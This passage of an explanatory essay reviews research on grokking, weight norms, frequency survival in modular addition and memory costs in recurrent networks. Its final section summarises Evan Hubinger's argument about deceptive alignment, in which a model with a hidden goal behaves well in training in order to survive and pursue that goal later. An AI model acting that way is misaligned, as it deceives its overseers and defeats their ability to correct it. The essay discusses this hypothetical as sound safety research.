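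Near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the network's answers. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new questions, including one at 83%. The theory allowed for this "semi-grokking" but didn't strictly imply it.

The results also depended on where training started. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on new questions with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already grokked still had about 70% accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, runs that began from the general solution reached a lower training loss than runs from random weights, so the random starts hadn't found the solution with the lowest loss. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

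Efficiency varied widely between random seeds. Varma and colleagues suggest that some sets of frequencies may be more efficient than others, and the score gaps calculated earlier make this plausible. A network with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 would have to make its scores about 40 times larger to be as confident as one with frequencies 1, 15 and 20.

### How much does the weight norm explain?

Varma and colleagues' explanation relies on weight decay, but networks can grok without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes a network with 100 hidden units that learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent. Its weight norm rose as it grokked. The paper attributes grokking to a move from lazy to rich learning. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from such cases that a falling weight norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable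 sign of it.

Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has its own bias towards efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this bias, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also says that classifiers can grok through the implicit bias of the training method, but says there is no known case of a network grokking a regression task (predicting a number) without weight decay.

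Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, reject weight decay and falling norms as the main explanation. They trained networks on 20% of the questions modulo 107, and none generalised within 30,000 iterations. When the networks also learned from the output probabilities of a model that had grokked addition modulo 113, they generalised quickly, even without weight decay and with rising norms. But those probabilities carry extra information, so the experiment doesn't show how a network settles on an algorithm when it learns from the right answers alone. The failure within 30,000 iterations also doesn't show that memorisation was more efficient, because training may have been too short. One of Varma and colleagues' networks reached full accuracy with only 12% of the questions, after about 18 million epochs.

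*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. In ordinary training on a given task, the networks grokked at nearly the same weight norm across different amounts of data and, with strong enough weight decay, across different learning rates. The researchers then held the norm fixed at values from 15% below this level to 15% above it by rescaling the weights after every step. The networks still grokked, but they took longer at higher norms. Based on the fitted curve, a 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time. Layer normalisation changed this effect.

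So grokking doesn't require a falling norm, even in networks where the norm strongly affects when grokking happens. This is a problem for the idea that networks grok only once the norm is low enough, but compatible with circuit efficiency. If the total norm is fixed, training can still lower the loss by shifting weight from a memorising circuit to a more efficient general one. Truong and colleagues controlled only the total, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

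### Which frequencies survive?

Starting values can also determine an algorithm's constants. In modular addition, the random starting embeddings contain every frequency, but only a few frequencies remain after training. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for features that predict which ones remain.

They made ten sets of starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training data. Between three and five frequencies typically survived. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embeddings, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85.

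To test whether a frequency's initial strength caused it to survive training, researchers changed the strength of one frequency before training began. A frequency made much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, and one made much weaker rarely did. They also built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others. The stronger of the two always survived, but the other sometimes didn't, and the trained network instead used frequencies that had started near zero.

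Frequencies that grew faster in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using both early growth and initial strength predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy, but this figure is hard to interpret because most frequencies don't survive. With p = 59, for example, there are 29 distinct frequencies, and if three to five survive, always predicting that a frequency won't survive would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The experiments that changed a frequency's strength are better evidence.

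He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a frequency's early lead can last. They analyse gradient flow in a network with one hidden layer, mainly with squaring in place of relu. Within each hidden unit, the frequency that starts with the greatest strength and the best match between the phases of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights grows fastest. Its growth compounds, so it eventually dominates the unit.

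In their experiments with p = 23 and 512 relu units, each unit ended up with one frequency, but together the units covered all 11. The starting weights therefore affected which units used which frequency, but not which frequencies the whole network used. Ding and colleagues' networks kept only a few frequencies, so there the starting weights also affected the algorithm's constants. The broad method stayed the same in both cases, but starting weights may sometimes affect it too, since Zhong and colleagues needed several tries before a wide transformer with standard attention learned Pizza.

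### Different costs favour different kinds of memory

Squared weights are only one penalty that might favour one solution over another. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) compares them with the amount of activity and the sensitivity to noise. The networks receive a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. The output at other times doesn't matter, so many solutions are possible.

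Their main model is a linear recurrent network with connections W among its units, input weights b and output weights c. Among the networks that do the task exactly, they looked for the one with the lowest value of

(total squared activity) + λ·(‖W‖² + ‖b‖²),

where λ sets the importance of small weights relative to low activity. They had to fix the length of c. Otherwise, making c larger and b smaller by the same factor could reduce the activity without limit while leaving the output unchanged. This is the same kind of rescaling that turns A into A′.

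When λ is very large, the best network stores the number in a single pattern of activity that barely fades unless the delay is short. The weights are small, but the network stays active for a long time. When λ is close to zero, good solutions pass the signal along a chain of many patterns, amplifying it at each step. Activity stays very low until the output is due, but the chain needs much larger weights.

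The chain is also sensitive to noise, and Qian and Pehlevan prove that any network with low activity must be. At each moment of the delay, let X be the size of the activity after a pulse of size 1, and let Q measure how strongly a small disturbance at that moment can change the final output. Because the output has to equal the input, X·Q can't be less than 1. If Eₓ and E_q are the totals of X² and Q² over time, it follows that

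Eₓ·E_q ≥ τ².

For example, with a delay of 10, a network with an activity cost of 1 must have a noise sensitivity of at least 100. By contrast, Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks with small hidden activations were also resistant to weight noise.

The same pattern appeared in non-linear networks that had to remember either +1 or −1. When training favoured small weights most, the networks stored each value in its own stable state. When it favoured low activity strongly enough, the stable states disappeared and the networks used precisely timed bursts of activity instead. These are different algorithms by most standards, because a stable state can hold a value after the delay ends, whereas a burst fades.

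Even without a penalty, gradient descent from small starting weights found a solution close to the one with the smallest weights. Researchers who use only ordinary training therefore see only part of the range of solutions. Qian and Pehlevan found that a model of mouse motor cortex best matched recordings when trained with an intermediate balance of costs and with noise. They don't explain how a brain would learn such a solution.

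### Algorithms that training can find in pieces

Gradient descent may not find a simple algorithm if no series of small improvements leads to it. According to the "low-hanging fruit" argument, SGD tends to find algorithms made of parts that each lower the loss on their own, even when a simpler one exists.

Suppose one algorithm consists of two circuits, each of which is useful by itself and needs ten parameters to be right. A second algorithm needs only 15 parameters to be right, but has no effect until all of them are. If each parameter had a one-in-two chance of being right, finding the two circuits separately would take about 1,024 guesses each, or 2,048 in total, while finding the second algorithm would take about 32,768. Yet the second algorithm takes up more volume in parameter space, so a random draw would be 32 times as likely to give it as the first. SGD follows slopes instead of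 guessing, so these numbers only illustrate the argument. The argument's proponents acknowledge that how easily a circuit forms also depends on the shape of the loss.

If the argument is right, a network will learn several methods side by side when they are about equally hard. To test this, its proponents made images that combined a handwritten digit with a small pattern. Both indicated the same label, so either was enough to classify the image. A network trained on them learned to recognise both, at similar rates. This supports the prediction, but it doesn't test whether SGD would reach a solution with 20 parameters in two parts rather than one with 15 parameters that must work together.

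Disabling one circuit raised the loss, which the researchers hadn't expected because the other circuit would still give the right answer. The loss was still about ten times lower than that of the disabled circuit alone. They concluded that the circuits weren't truly redundant, because each contributed some information. In modular addition, circuits for different frequencies often formed in groups of two or three, whereas a purely greedy search should find them one at a time, at random intervals.

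Grokking also limits the argument, because the solution a network learns first isn't always the one it ends with. In grokking, networks first memorise the training data, which is easy to learn bit by bit, but further training can replace memorisation with a general method.

### Path dependence and deceptive models

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks how much the result of training depends on the course it takes, a property called path dependence. If path dependence is high, runs on the same task can end with very different models, depending on what each learned along the way. If it is low, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. Hubinger treats these as two ends of a range and considers both plausible, though he leans slightly towards low path dependence.

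He uses the distinction to compare models whose behaviour in training is identical. Suppose one model does what its developers want because that is its goal. Another has a different goal, but behaves well in training so that it can survive and pursue that goal later. Hubinger calls the second model "deceptively aligned". Both have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the implicit bias of the training method.

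He illustrates this with a simpler choice. A network learning to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another could use either colour or shape, since both fit the training data equally well. He reports that networks always go by colour when the colours are swapped, so they are consistently biased towards one rule. The network trained on digits and patterns learned both of its rules, perhaps because its designers had made them about equally hard.

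If path dependence is high, Hubinger would estimate how many changes each kind of model takes to reach and how much each change improves performance, much as in the low-hanging fruit argument. If it is low, he would ask which kind is simplest. He argues that deception is the default outcome. His analysis assumes that training will become demanding enough that a model has to understand fully what its developers want. Both the aligned and the deceptive model would have that understanding.

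As evidence of high path dependence, he cites the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, which behaved very differently when a shortcut failed. They show directly that runs can match in training and behave differently elsewhere, though this result comes from brief fine-tuning of a small model. He also cites reinforcement learning (training by reward), where identical set-ups sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. This shows the path can determine whether a model learns a task, but it is weaker evidence about which of two models that have both learned the task training will produce.

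His example of low path dependence is grokking, where networks eventually reach an exact solution. But later experiments showed that networks can use different frequencies and still answer every question correctly, and Varma and colleagues' results on small datasets depended on the starting weights. Path dependence can therefore be low for behaviour and higher for the constants or the weights.

Hubinger's other example is Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling. Such a comparison groups networks by their outputs, so it can't show whether training favours an aligned model or a deceptive one that behaves the same way on the test.

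Aligned and deceptive models are also much harder to compare than the algorithms in small networks. We can add up the squared weights of A and B, and Varma and colleagues could measure the norm needed for memorisation. Hubinger has no such measurements, and he says that researchers don't understand these biases well, so his estimates of which model is simpler or easier to reach rest on judgement.

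Low path dependence wouldn't be reassuring in itself, because training again with new seeds would produce the same kind of model each time, whether aligned or deceptive. Developers would have to change the data, the architecture or the training method to get a different kind. If path dependence is high, some runs might produce aligned models and others deceptive ones, and changes early in training could have a large effect on which kind a run produces.
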